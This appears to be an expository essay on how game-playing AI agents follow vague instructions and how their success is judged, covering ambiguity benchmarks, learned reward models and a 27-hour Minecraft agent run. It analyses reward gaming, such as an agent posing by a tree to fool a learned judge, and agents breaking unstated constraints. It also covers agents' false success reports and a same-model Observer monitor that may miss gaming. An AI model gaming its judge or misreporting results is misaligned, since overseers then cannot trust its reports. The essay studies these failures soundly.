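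Models can learn the task from examples. After training on Ambi3D, the ten existing models scored between 76.9% and 82.8% on new scenes, and AmbiVer scored 84.8%. Many of these models are small by current standards, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better without such training. But the test is easier than ordinary life, because the researchers discarded every instruction whose clarity the annotators disagreed about.

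### How should the agent do it?

People rarely say how they want something done, often because they do not think of it until they see it done badly. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) call this a "specification gap" in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, their work on a robot arm. They found that the first instruction often omits geometric and physical details that the task depends on. Their example of a correction is that the grasp was too high and the robot should pick the object up from the rim.

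In SIMA's tests, the people judging the videos applied a requirement about how a task was done. Each had played the game for at least 16 hours, and Abi Raad and colleagues had told them to fail any attempt that began with irrelevant actions. This is apparently why some experienced players failed "recharge the mining beam" after opening the starship's menu. Others seem to have failed "mine oxygen" because they switched to the game's analysis mode after scanning.

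The instruction was to recharge the mining beam. The judges, in effect, added the condition that the agent do nothing unnecessary first. This condition is useful in a test, but many speakers would not intend it, since a player at home would hardly mind if the agent briefly opened the wrong menu.

The rule also leaves judges to decide what counts as irrelevant. For example, someone who opens the starship's menu may be looking for the beam. Abi Raad and colleagues say that a score of 100% may be unattainable because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks. "Collect wood" has the same kind of limit, except that it comes from what players want rather than how judges interpret the task.

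Typically five judges rated each video. For example, if each judge independently had a 70% chance of passing an attempt, a majority vote would pass it about 84% of the time, however well the player had carried out their own reading of the instruction. The experienced players' overall success rate of 60% therefore depends on the instructions and the judging as well as the players' skill.

### Where should the agent stop?

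An instruction like "open the map" has an obvious end, but "collect wood" does not. Even "go to the river" leaves the agent to choose a place on the bank.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, studied ambiguity in the written directions that agents follow through simulated buildings. They distinguish directional ambiguity, where several routes fit the directions, from docking ambiguity, where several stopping places fit. They took 100 successful and 100 failed runs by the existing agent StreamVLN and asked three multimodal models to judge whether each instruction had either problem. The models received the instruction and ten images from the correct route, but not the agent's own route, so the agent's behavior could not affect their judgments.

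On average, the models found directional ambiguity in 48.3% of the failed runs and 22.7% of the successful ones. They also found docking ambiguity more often in the failed runs, by 17.7 percentage points. Half of all runs in this sample failed, so the directional figures imply a failure rate of about 68% when directions were ambiguous and 40% when they were clear.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity directly increases the likelihood of failure, but the comparison shows only that the two are correlated. A long route through a complicated building is harder both to follow and to describe, so the building could account for some of the difference.

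In a further experiment, the researchers changed what their own agent, StereoNav, knew about its destination. StereoNav sees a red marker on the screen at the target, or at the edge of the screen if the target is out of view. It succeeded 72.8% of the time with the marker in the right place, but only 50.6% of the time when they moved the marker by an average of 2 metres. A small error about where to stop can therefore make an otherwise good run fail. But a misplaced marker misleads the agent, so a vague instruction may do less harm.

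### How much can a speaker leave out?

People leave details out of instructions partly because their listeners can work them out. *VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can work them out too. The researchers removed whatever a person would not need from detailed household instructions, so that "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread". Three annotators had to agree that each short version kept the same meaning and was still clear in its scene. The researchers tested the resulting 1,303 pairs of instructions in AI2-THOR, a simulator of ordinary rooms.

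All six agents succeeded less often. Their success rates fell by an average of 7.97 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. GPT-4o, the most successful, fell from 49.1% to 39.5%. These models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may cope better.

The agents' success rate fell from 40% to 16% when the short version of an instruction was vaguer about quantity, and from 33% to 13% when it referred to an object less directly. The rate fell less, from 62% to 48%, when the short version left out where to find an object, perhaps because the agent could look around. The quantity figures probably come from only about 25 pairs of instructions, since those rates are all multiples of 4%.

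Performance fell further when instructions had more types of omission, by 11.84% with one type and 40% with four or more. Qu and colleagues interpret this as omissions reinforcing each other, but four separate drops of 11.84% would add up to 47%. In 270 trials on a real robot arm, success also fell, from 77.8% with the full instructions to 45.9% with the short ones.

Making the model larger did not reduce the loss from shorter instructions. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL lost 34.7% of its original success when the instructions were shorter, compared with 10.9% for a middle-sized version and 4.2% for the smallest. The smallest version's result is weak evidence, because it succeeded only 1.9% of the time with full instructions, and its drop to 1.8% amounts to one or two tasks. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as concentrating on the object and its final state, reduced the largest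 version's loss to 11.3% but also lowered its success with full instructions from 43.5% to 40.0%.

Some of the short versions seem to change the goal. "Cook the tomato in the microwave, put it on the counter by the sink" became "Cook the tomato and place it by the sink", which no longer requires the microwave or the counter. Qu and colleagues say that relaxing a constraint on position allows more solutions. They probably checked both versions against the original goal, in which case an agent could follow the short instruction and still fail. In another case, an agent told to "wash the cabbage" used the tap instead of the sink, then put the cabbage on the counter as requested. The researchers count this as a failure of understanding, but it resembles what the players did when they opened the wrong menu before recharging their beam.

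A speaker could avoid many of these problems by saying more. But longer instructions are harder for the agent, because each added detail makes a new instruction that it has to distinguish from the others. Xie and colleagues call the failure to distinguish them "task ambiguity", which uses "ambiguity" in a different sense. Every instruction in their experiments has exactly one meaning, so the speaker has left nothing open, but the agent has not learned which meaning belongs to which instruction.

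This helps explain why success collapsed in the experiment that used numbers as instructions. The training data stayed at 1,024 attempts once there were 16 or more numbers. With 512 numbers, the agent had about two attempts per number to learn from, and only half of all the attempts had reached the right place.

Xie and colleagues also make the idea precise. Let Q(s,a,g) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s under instruction g. Two instructions have different meanings if their Q-values differ by at least δ on average. To tell M tasks apart with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to have a number of training samples proportional to

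log(3M²/η) / δ².

With η at 5%, going from 10 tasks to 1,000 only about doubles this number, while halving δ quadruples it. By this measure, the similarity between tasks is a bigger problem than how many there are.

Constraints can be particularly hard to learn. "Collect wood" and "collect wood, but not from the house" require the same behaviour everywhere in the forest except near the house. The average difference between them is therefore small, and an agent may need a lot of practice to learn what the extra words change. An agent built on a language model starts with a better idea of what they mean, but it still has to learn to act on them.

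Xie and colleagues' method, DAIL, makes instructions easier for an agent to tell apart. It learns the whole range of rewards that may follow an action instead of only the average, and it trains the agent to match each instruction with the play that carries it out. On new tasks in a simple grid world, the agent succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% with the standard method DAIL builds on. For instructions to put one object next to another, the success rate rose from 27.6% to 49.1%.

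### When the missing part is a constraint

The most detailed comparison of different gaps in instructions comes from agents that use software tools, not from games. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 tasks, such as counting the lines in a file, scheduling a meeting and setting the permissions on a folder. It includes a full version of each task and six weaker ones, each with one part ambiguous or missing, either the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs.

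The researchers scored two things separately. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full version, including any that the researchers had withheld from it. The figures are percentages of all runs:

| Version | Complete | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
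| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

On average, blurring or removing the goal reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points, while doing the same to the constraints reduced it by only 2.1 points. The share of runs that were both complete and compliant was similar, however, at 18.7% for unclear goals and 16.8% for unclear constraints. The two kinds of failure still look quite different to the person who gave the task.

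When the goal was missing, 80% of runs broke no rules but did not complete the task. The person can usually see that the work is unfinished and explain what they want. When the constraints were missing, 77.5% of runs completed the task, and all of those completed runs broke a rule. The person sees the result they asked for, so they have little reason to check whether a rule was broken.

Among completed runs, under 1% broke a rule with full instructions, 5.6% did with an unclear goal, and 77.5% did with unclear constraints. A finished task is normally good evidence that the agent did what the person wanted, but it wasn't here when the constraints were unclear.

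A missing constraint is more dangerous than an unclear goal because the mistake is harder to notice, even though the two cause about as many failures. In Valheim, a player whose agent stands still after an unclear request will notice within seconds and try again. But if the player asks for wood and the agent takes it from a wall of the house, the game still displays the usual message, so a program that reads the screen would record a success. The agent gets no sign that it has made a mistake, and the player may not find the hole until much later.

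The design of Huang and colleagues' tasks makes the figures for constraints look worse. In the meeting task, the full instructions forbade agents to open certain protected files, and the descriptions of the tools for opening them warned that they were private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints dropped the ban and the warnings, and told agents to use any such material that seemed useful. An agent that opened the files was following its instructions, so the score of zero doesn't show recklessness. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it still told agents not to retrieve material that was clearly secret. Even there, agents complied in fewer than half of the runs.

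The scoring was also strict about goals. In one ambiguous version, the agent had to "pick a suitable summary" of a file, but only the number of lines counted as correct, so a sensible paragraph about the contents would have failed.

The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to games. The researchers deliberately offered tools the agents were not supposed to use, whereas an agent trained on human play may avoid the player's house out of habit. But people generally check whether they got what they asked for, so broken constraints can escape notice in games too.

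A more capable agent is not necessarily better at working out what an instruction leaves out. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models with full instructions, but the lowest average success rates across the six weaker versions of the instructions.

Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents actually asked would have raised success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only about 3 points when the constraints were unclear. An agent can tell when it has no goal, but it has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of.

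## Who decides that an instruction has been carried out?

An instruction such as "collect wood" comes without a score, so anyone who wants to test an agent on it, or train the agent by reinforcement learning, needs a success check. In symbols, the check is a function

C(τ,g),

which is 1 if the play τ counts as carrying out the instruction g, and 0 if it doesn't. When the verdict serves as the reward, training pushes the agent towards play for which C(τ,g) = 1, whatever the speaker meant by g. A written reward therefore still stands behind the words. SIMA, which learned by copying people, needed such checks only for testing.

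Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, explain why such checks are hard to write, using the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A great many arrangements are correct, because the L can be anywhere and face any way, and stray blue blocks don't matter. A program that checks this instruction has to encode what "L-like" means, and one that checks every instruction has to encode what every word means. Winograd did this by hand for SHRDLU's small world. Bahdanau and colleagues argue that doing it for all of ordinary language would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding. If a programmer could do that, there would be much less need to train an agent to understand instructions.

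### What each kind of check can see

The SIMA Team used the first three of these checks in their tests of SIMA 2, and the fourth when the agent practised on its own:

| Check | What it uses | Where it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game state | The game's own record of objects, positions and events | Games that reveal this record | Anything the game doesn't record or the rule leaves out |
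| Screen text and pixels | Messages, menus and colours, plus the agent's key presses | Most commercial games | Results that leave no clear trace on the screen |
| Human raters | A video of the attempt | Almost any instruction | Events off screen, and details that raters overlook |
| A model's score | A video of the attempt and the instruction | Almost any instruction | Whatever the model misreads in either |

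Research environments and the Minecraft tests reveal their internal state, but commercial games generally don't. For each task in a game like Valheim, someone therefore has to write a program that looks for particular words or colours on the screen. This takes work, but the program can then judge any number of attempts. Where such a program wasn't easy to write, the team paid for five human ratings of each video.

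The same instruction can have different checks in different games. For "gather wood", a program with access to the game state can look at what the agent is carrying. A program that sees only the screen has to wait for a message that the agent has picked something up. An agent that picks up a log and drops it again could pass the screen check but fail the game-state check.

### Passing with a flash of text

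SIMA's original screen check recorded a success the first time the right text appeared, whether or not the agent had been trying to carry out the instruction. An agent that pressed keys more or less at random could pass "open the map" if the map appeared briefly and closed again. If the task was to point at an item in a menu, the agent could pass by sweeping the cursor across the whole menu.

For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team changed the check in two ways. Where the task allowed it, the text had to stay on the screen for several seconds. The team say this favours intentional behaviour, because an agent that treats the task as finished will pause. In some tasks, the agent failed if it took too many further actions after succeeding. This rule tests whether the agent detects that it has finished, which matters in a real session because the next instruction starts from wherever the last one ended.

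An agent that opens the map by accident and then happens to stop will still pass. An agent can also fail after doing what the user wanted, for example if it picks up the wood and immediately sets off for home. SIMA's success rate fell under the revised tests, but they were also harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't show how many of its earlier successes were accidents.

### Reading success from the game

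Two test suites from 2026 read success directly from the game's state instead of the screen. One is GameWorld, the set of browser games later used to test VISTA and AutoPILOT. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GameWorld* that screen-reading programs and model judges both add noise to the results. They inserted a small program into each game to report quantities such as the score, the player's coordinates, and the number of lives or coins. They chose 233 of these quantities by hand, about seven per game, and set a target value for each task.

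The same numbers also give partial credit. If b is the value at the start, T the target and q the best value the agent reaches, its progress is

(q − b) / (T − b),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. An agent that has to collect ten coins and never holds more than four gets 40%. The best agent in the original tests completed 21.2% of the tasks, but its average progress was 41.9%, so it often got part of the way. A student who had never played the games completed 55.3%. VISTA has since done better than either.

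The check always returns the same result for the same game state, so any variation between runs comes from the agent and the game. When Ouyang and colleagues ran four agents through the whole suite ten times each, the standard deviation of the success rates was between 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points. This precision is possible because success on every task is measured by a number in the game. Each sentence the agent receives therefore corresponds to a target score, much like those researchers used before they gave agents instructions.

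In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to missions from Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game about crime in a large open city. They rebuilt 103 tasks in a simpler 3D world whose state they could read, and added 47 shooting tasks that use images from the game. An agent's announcement that it has finished does not count as completing a task. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, completed 70.9% of the tasks, while three experienced players averaged 89.8%.

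A success check has to specify details that the instruction leaves open. In a car chase, for example, the general instructions tell the agent to intercept and stop the target before it reaches its destination. To succeed, the agent must hit the target from the front and then hold it at 3 metres per second or less for 1.5 seconds. During that time, the agent must stay ahead of the target, remain less than 2.5 metres from it, and move at no more than 4 metres per second. Someone had to choose each of these figures, and different choices would change which attempts succeed.

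Other rules close loopholes. Passing underneath a rooftop doesn't count as reaching it, and an agent in the middle of a jump hasn't yet arrived somewhere on foot. A target that slows down for a corner doesn't count as stopped. These rules work well, but only against mistakes the designers thought of.

Chen and colleagues also used the checks for training. They gave the model Qwen3.8-27B 50 new walking routes and rewarded each attempt with

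R = S + 0.3(1 − S)P − 0.1L.

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. P is the share of the original distance to the goal that the agent has closed by the end, and L is 1 if the attempt takes more than 100 rounds. A success therefore scores at least 0.9 and a failure at most 0.3, so reaching the goal always scores higher than only getting close. An agent gains nothing by walking back and forth, because only its final distance counts, whereas the boat in CoastRunners could keep collecting points for as long as it circled.

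After this training, the model's success on the suite's own walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. It also completed 23 of 100 tasks in the real Grand Theft Auto V, up from 15. People had to judge those tasks by watching the recordings for signs of success, such as the route disappearing from the map on arrival.

Reading the game's state gives exact, repeatable results and makes automatic rewards possible, but it only works for instructions that someone can turn into a rule about recorded quantities. "Make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", the example from the report on SIMA, is hard to check even in a game that records the position of every rock, because someone still has to decide which arrangements count as a pile and whether a passer-by would notice it. Instructions to make something look good, or to help another player without getting in the way, are even harder to check.

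### Judges who read the same sentence

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes four Minecraft tasks in simple English and supplies no reward function, because the organisers deliberately chose tasks for which they expected one to be hard to write. Teams received recordings of people doing each task and could train their agents however they liked. People then judged the agents using the same descriptions the teams had worked from.

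In GTAGym, the rule that decides whether an instruction has been carried out contains numbers that the instruction omits. In BASALT, judges rather than a program assessed the results, using the same description that the teams had read. The judges still had to fill any gaps in the description, and the teams could only guess how they would do it.

The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well overall, although each did well on different tasks. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the organisers of the following year's competition used the human judgments to rank entries with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for players of competitive games. Such a ranking identifies the best entry, which may still do the task badly.

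People can judge a competition, but reinforcement learning produces too many attempts for them to judge. Bahdanau and colleagues trained some of their agents for well over 100 million steps, in attempts of 30 steps each, or more than three million attempts. When no one can write a rule for judging a task, researchers need to train a model to decide which of those attempts to reward.

### Learning the check from examples

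A reward model scores an agent's behaviour, and those scores serve as the reward in training. Luketina and colleagues describe a common design in which one network learns to link an instruction to the situation it describes, and its output is used to reward a second network that learns to act. Bahdanau and colleagues built such a system, AGILE, for a small grid where an agent moves coloured blocks.

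AGILE's reward model receives an instruction g and an image of the grid s, and estimates the probability D(g,s) that the image shows the instruction carried out. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever D(g,s) is above 0.5. The two networks learn together:

1. The researchers supply examples of instructions, each with an image of a correct result.
2. The agent tries to follow instructions, and the system stores the images it produces.
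3. The reward model learns to give the supplied images a high probability and the agent's images a low one.
4. The agent learns to produce images that the reward model accepts.

As the agent improves, more of its images are correct, but step 3 still treats them as failures. AGILE therefore ranks the agent's images by D(g,s), discards the top 75%, which probably include the correct ones, and uses only the rest as examples of failure. With fewer images discarded, the agent learned faster at first but then got worse.

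The first test used 990 instructions in a simple formal language, such as one that means "put a red circle above a blue square". Even this is ambiguous, because "above" could mean immediately above or anywhere higher up. The researchers chose the first meaning, and the reward model had to learn it from the examples. The agent eventually succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent trained on a hand-written reward reached 99.9% with the help of an extra prediction task. AGILE needed more than 100,000 examples for its best results, and with 8,000 it reached about 60%.

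The second test came closer to a task with no written rule. Its 36 instructions asked for shapes made of blocks, and about 390 million arrangements were correct. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote no reward function for it and judged 200 attempts by eye. The agent made the right shape 58% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts with four blocks on the grid but only 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in its way.

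A learned reward model can also still recognise a correct result after the agent's learned behaviour stops working. In one experiment, researchers made red squares impossible to move, and success on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. They then let the agent practise with the old reward model, without updating it, and success rose to 69.3%.

AGILE needs examples of correct results for its own small world. *MineDojo* (2022) instead used YouTube videos to train its reward model, MineCLIP, which STEVE-1 later used as well. MineCLIP scores how well a clip of play matches a sentence, so it can reward an agent for following an instruction without anyone writing a rule for that task. On tasks with an exact success condition, agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well as agents trained with detailed hand-written rewards.

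MineDojo also has "creative" tasks, which have no exact condition for success. On these tasks, agents trained with MineCLIP clearly beat agents trained with CLIP, a general model for matching images and text. But MineDojo also used MineCLIP to estimate whether the agents had succeeded, which gives an advantage to agents trained with it. The result is therefore reliable only to the extent that MineCLIP's judgments agree with people's.

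### When the judge rewards failure

A judge can reject a success (a false negative) or accept a failure (a false positive). Suppose that an agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts at a new task, and that the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The judge then accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so half of the attempts it rewards are failures. The measured success rate is 18%, when the true rate is 10%.

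In general, if the agent succeeds with probability p, and the judge accepts successes at rate a and failures at rate b, the share of rewarded attempts that are real successes is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, only half of the attempts the judge accepts are real successes. This share is 90% when the agent succeeds half the time, but only about 8% when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The judge is therefore least useful at the start, when the agent most needs guidance. While successes are rare, false positives also matter more than false negatives. For the agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, accepting every success would raise the share only from 50% to 53%, but accepting 1% of failures instead of 10% would raise it to 91%.

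This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, but training can make them much more common. Suppose the judge always accepts a video in which the agent stands in front of a tree with its axe raised. A real attempt to collect wood earns a reward 18% of the time, while standing by the tree earns one every time. Training will favour standing by the tree, and the reported success rate will climb towards 100% as the true rate falls to zero.

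Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this kind of problem in practice in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They studied rewards based on how similar the embedding of an instruction was to the embedding of what the agent had done, using CLIP and a related model for video. They took matching pairs of instruction and play and broke the match by putting "do not" in front of the instruction, reversing the play, swapping the order of two steps or cutting one step out. The models still gave many of these pairs high scores. A model like this might reward an agent for only picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine.

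In Montezuma's Revenge, an old and difficult platform game, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room. It received rewards all over the room, including for falling off cliffs. The researchers then compared different sources of extra reward in three games, where the games themselves gave reward only rarely. Higher scores are better:

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
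|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Seeing something new | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, corrected | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, corrected, and seeing something new | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the similarity reward than when it ignored the instructions and explored with no extra reward.

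Huang and colleagues tested which reward errors harm learning more by starting with a perfect reward and corrupting it in two ways. One version failed to reward some of the correct places. The other rewarded every correct place but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 in some wrong ones. The second version harmed learning more, even though each false reward was small. When a reward is missing, the agent keeps searching, but a false reward signals progress when the agent may have to go back.

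Their correction gives out rewards more sparingly. The agent gets a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity score passes a high threshold. The reward is then 1 − f, where f is how often the score passed that threshold in the previous round of play. If the score passed the threshold for climbing a ladder 70% of the time, whatever the agent was doing, the reward for climbing the ladder drops to 0.3. This tripled the agent's game score in Minigrid. It didn't help in Crafter, where even the best corrected version did worse than no extra reward.

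In AGILE, by contrast, between 20% and 50% of the rewards early in training were false positives, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that these helped the agent to get started. The results probably differ because AGILE's reward model kept learning from the agent's failures, so a trick that earned a false reward soon became an example of what to reject. Huang and colleagues didn't update their reward models while the agents were training, so a trick that worked once went on working. They also acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

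### Gemini as task setter and judge

The models in that study were small, and they compressed a whole instruction into one list of numbers, which makes "not" and the order of events easy to lose. A large vision-language model can watch a video and read the instruction as a sentence, so it should make fewer mistakes of this kind. The SIMA Team used Gemini in this way to let SIMA 2 improve without further recordings of people. Their loop has four steps:

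1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the running game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A separate Gemini model, the judge, watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The team train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the loop starts again.

The task setter can also use the judge's scores to choose more tasks of the kinds the agent does badly.

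The judge follows a written rubric that covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. To write the rubric, the team used a small set of recordings and adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. These comparisons show whether the judge ranks attempts correctly, but they are weaker evidence that 50 is the right score to separate failure from success.

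The team first tried the loop in ASKA, the Viking game they had left out of SIMA 2's training. To see whether practice alone helped, they replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of these tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

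The judge that gave these scores also supplied the training signal, so they would rise whether SIMA 2 got better at the tasks or learned what the judge tends to accept, like the agent that stands by the tree. The rubric also gives credit for directness, which weakens the comparison with people. A player who looks around on the way to the berries may score lower than SIMA 2 even if both gather them. The team describe skills SIMA 2 gained, such as finding a rain collector and putting out a campfire, so at least some of the improvement was real. They could measure how much by running the improved agent on the screen-reading tests they had already written for ASKA.

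A second experiment offers a more independent check. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and it was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering, crafting and building. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu but learned to use it after the task setter gave it extra practice. The team then started a new game and gave the agent step-by-step instructions to work through the technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to unlock others. The improved agent got much further than SIMA or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

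ASKA's rules determine whether a player has built a shelter. The agent needs the right materials and tools, which it can't get by producing a video that only looks convincing. A completed shelter is therefore better evidence than the rising scores, although it covers only one route through one game. A person chose every instruction, so the result shows that the agent could carry out the steps, but not that it could have planned them.

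The last experiment took place in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised, such as walking to a red mushroom, so it had not just memorised the cities. But the same judge scored both sets of tasks, so SIMA 2 may have learned behaviour that earns high scores in both settings whether or not it completes the task.

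Success is also harder to check independently in Genie 3 than in ASKA. Genie 3 generates images, with no crafting rules or list of objects that a program could check. In practice, a person or another model has to watch the video to tell whether SIMA 2 found the lollipop.

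## Can an agent satisfy the words and miss the wish?

Most of SIMA's instructions took less than 10 seconds to carry out, which left the agent little time to find an unusual way of satisfying them. An agent that follows a single instruction for a whole day will run into many situations the speaker never considered, and it has to act in each one. In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a detailed account of agents doing this in Minecraft.

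### One goal for 27 hours

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four agents in a newly generated world and gave them one goal, "to defeat the Ender Dragon", the boss at the end of the game. The instruction added, "This is the only criterion", and "Any means of meeting it within the rules of survival mode is permitted". In survival mode, the ordinary way of playing, monsters attack and players have to find their own materials.

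The agents also had general instructions that Google DeepMind uses for every environment. These told them to check the results of their actions, keep notes, report honestly, and pursue the objective instead of exploiting flaws in the environment or its evaluation.

Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs, not by watching the screen and pressing keys as SIMA did. A program might, for example, walk to a place and mine all the iron nearby. A software library called Mineflayer ran the program in the game and returned text about the agent's position, health and belongings, or about an error. Mineflayer can walk, dig, craft and attack on command, but the agent had to decide what to do and in what order. A typical program ran for about half a minute. The agents talked to each other through the game's chat and shared their notes.

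Within two hours, the agents had iron tools, diamonds and a portal to the Nether, a dangerous second world that holds some of the materials they needed. Getting one of those materials home took more than six hours, partly because the agent carrying it burned to death. To find the hidden way to the dragon, one agent threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths from two places, and calculated where the lines crossed, but its answer was 43 metres off.

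The fight took nearly 14 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon. It suggested climbing stacked dirt to punch the crystals. The team destroyed all ten and killed the dragon 39 minutes later, 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

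The instruction left almost everything open, but it included the sentence "This is the only criterion," so the number of deaths, the lost equipment and the state of the landscape did not count. A player with a house and a chest full of tools could not honestly add that sentence. If they asked the same team to defeat the dragon in their own world, they might well object to 605 deaths, since players drop what they are carrying when they die.

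### Jumping into the void

The dragon sometimes got stuck during the fight. The agents worked out that the game would reset the dragon if they all left its world, the End. Jumping off the edge into the void is a quick way to leave, because a player who dies wakes up in their bed in the main world. About 17 and a half hours into the run, all four agents jumped on purpose within six minutes of each other. Faldor and colleagues point out that human players use the same shortcut.

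The goal as worded seems to permit this. Dying is part of survival mode, and the agents used no cheat commands. The general instruction not to exploit flaws is harder to apply, because a stuck dragon is arguably a flaw, and the agents relied on the game unloading an empty area. But the reset only made the fight work again, which is more like restarting a frozen program than profiting from a bug. Attacking the dragon while it was stuck and unable to fight back would have been more questionable.

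The agents' access to hidden information raises a bigger doubt. They could use Mineflayer to identify blocks behind solid rock, and they could read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase. Many multiplayer servers ban tools that let people see through rock. The agents had permission to use this one because the researchers supplied it, but someone who asked a friend to win "within the rules of survival mode" would probably not expect the friend to use such a tool.

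The game's log shows that the dragon died, but not whether the agents killed it in an acceptable way. Faldor and colleagues checked this partly with a fifth agent, the Observer, which followed the run without playing. They had told it to check the players' claims and report any specification gaming or invented results. It reported no gaming, and the researchers found none when they read a sample of the logs. The Observer runs on the same model as the players, so it may interpret the rules as they do and overlook the same problems. The researchers are better placed to judge, because they wrote the goal and know what they meant.

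The players' reports were sometimes wrong. One program announced a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later. Another agent reported that it was bringing back materials one second after it had burned to death, and a teammate noticed the contradiction within three minutes. Both look like mistakes rather than attempts to deceive, but anyone relying on the chat alone would have been misled for a while.

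The run shows that an agent can pursue a short goal for more than a day without obviously gaming it. It doesn't show how often agents do this, because it was a single run, on the Easy setting, in a game the model already knew well. The goal was also unusually hard to fake, because the game records whether the dragon is dead and the agents had no simple way to produce that record without killing it.

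### What "the wish" could mean

Whether an agent has missed the speaker's wish depends on what counts as the wish. Gabriel lists six things that an agent could follow. The examples on the right apply them to a Valheim player who asks for wood:

| The agent follows | Meaning | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Take the nearest wood, even from the player's house |
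| Expressed intentions | What the person means | Bring enough for a hut and leave the house alone |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Bring the kind of wood the player usually builds with |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if they were rational and informed | Bring a better kind that the player hasn't heard of |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Fetch food first, because the player is about to go hungry |
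| Values | What is morally right, as the person or society sees it | Leave timber that belongs to another player |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour is a poor guide to preferences because many goals can explain the same choices and people sometimes choose things that hurt them. A rational, informed person can still want to harm others. An act may be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft can be. He therefore favours principles based on values, which can still leave people considerable freedom to direct the agent.

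His argument is mainly about much more powerful systems. In a game, the player's intention is usually the right standard, because the stakes are low and players are entitled to build an ugly hut or go hungry. An agent that fetched berries when its player wanted wood would be annoying, even if it was right that the player needed berries more. But the intention has to include limits the player would have mentioned if they had thought of them, such as leaving the house intact.

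When other people share the game world, their claims matter too. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whose preferences, goals or well-being an AI system should serve, and whether developers should consider anyone besides the user. On a shared Valheim server, an agent could do exactly what its player intended by emptying a neighbour's woodpile, and the neighbour would still have a fair complaint.

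An agent can also miss the wish when the player has chosen their words well. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, trace misspecification to mistakes by the system's designer, which can arise in three places:

- The data. For example, recordings labelled in hindsight may connect "collect wood" with walking to the river.
- The training process. An algorithm can teach an agent something unwanted even if the data are good.
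- Situations unlike those in training. The designer may never have considered what the agent should do there.

The player controls none of these. Only the designer writes a fixed reward, but an agent that takes instructions can go wrong because of either the designer or the person instructing it.

Kenton and colleagues contrasted agents that only produce text with "delegate agents" that act on someone's behalf. They acknowledged that the distinction is fuzzy, because people can connect a text-producing agent to machinery. The Minecraft agents, for example, produced only text, but much of it was programs that moved four players around a world.

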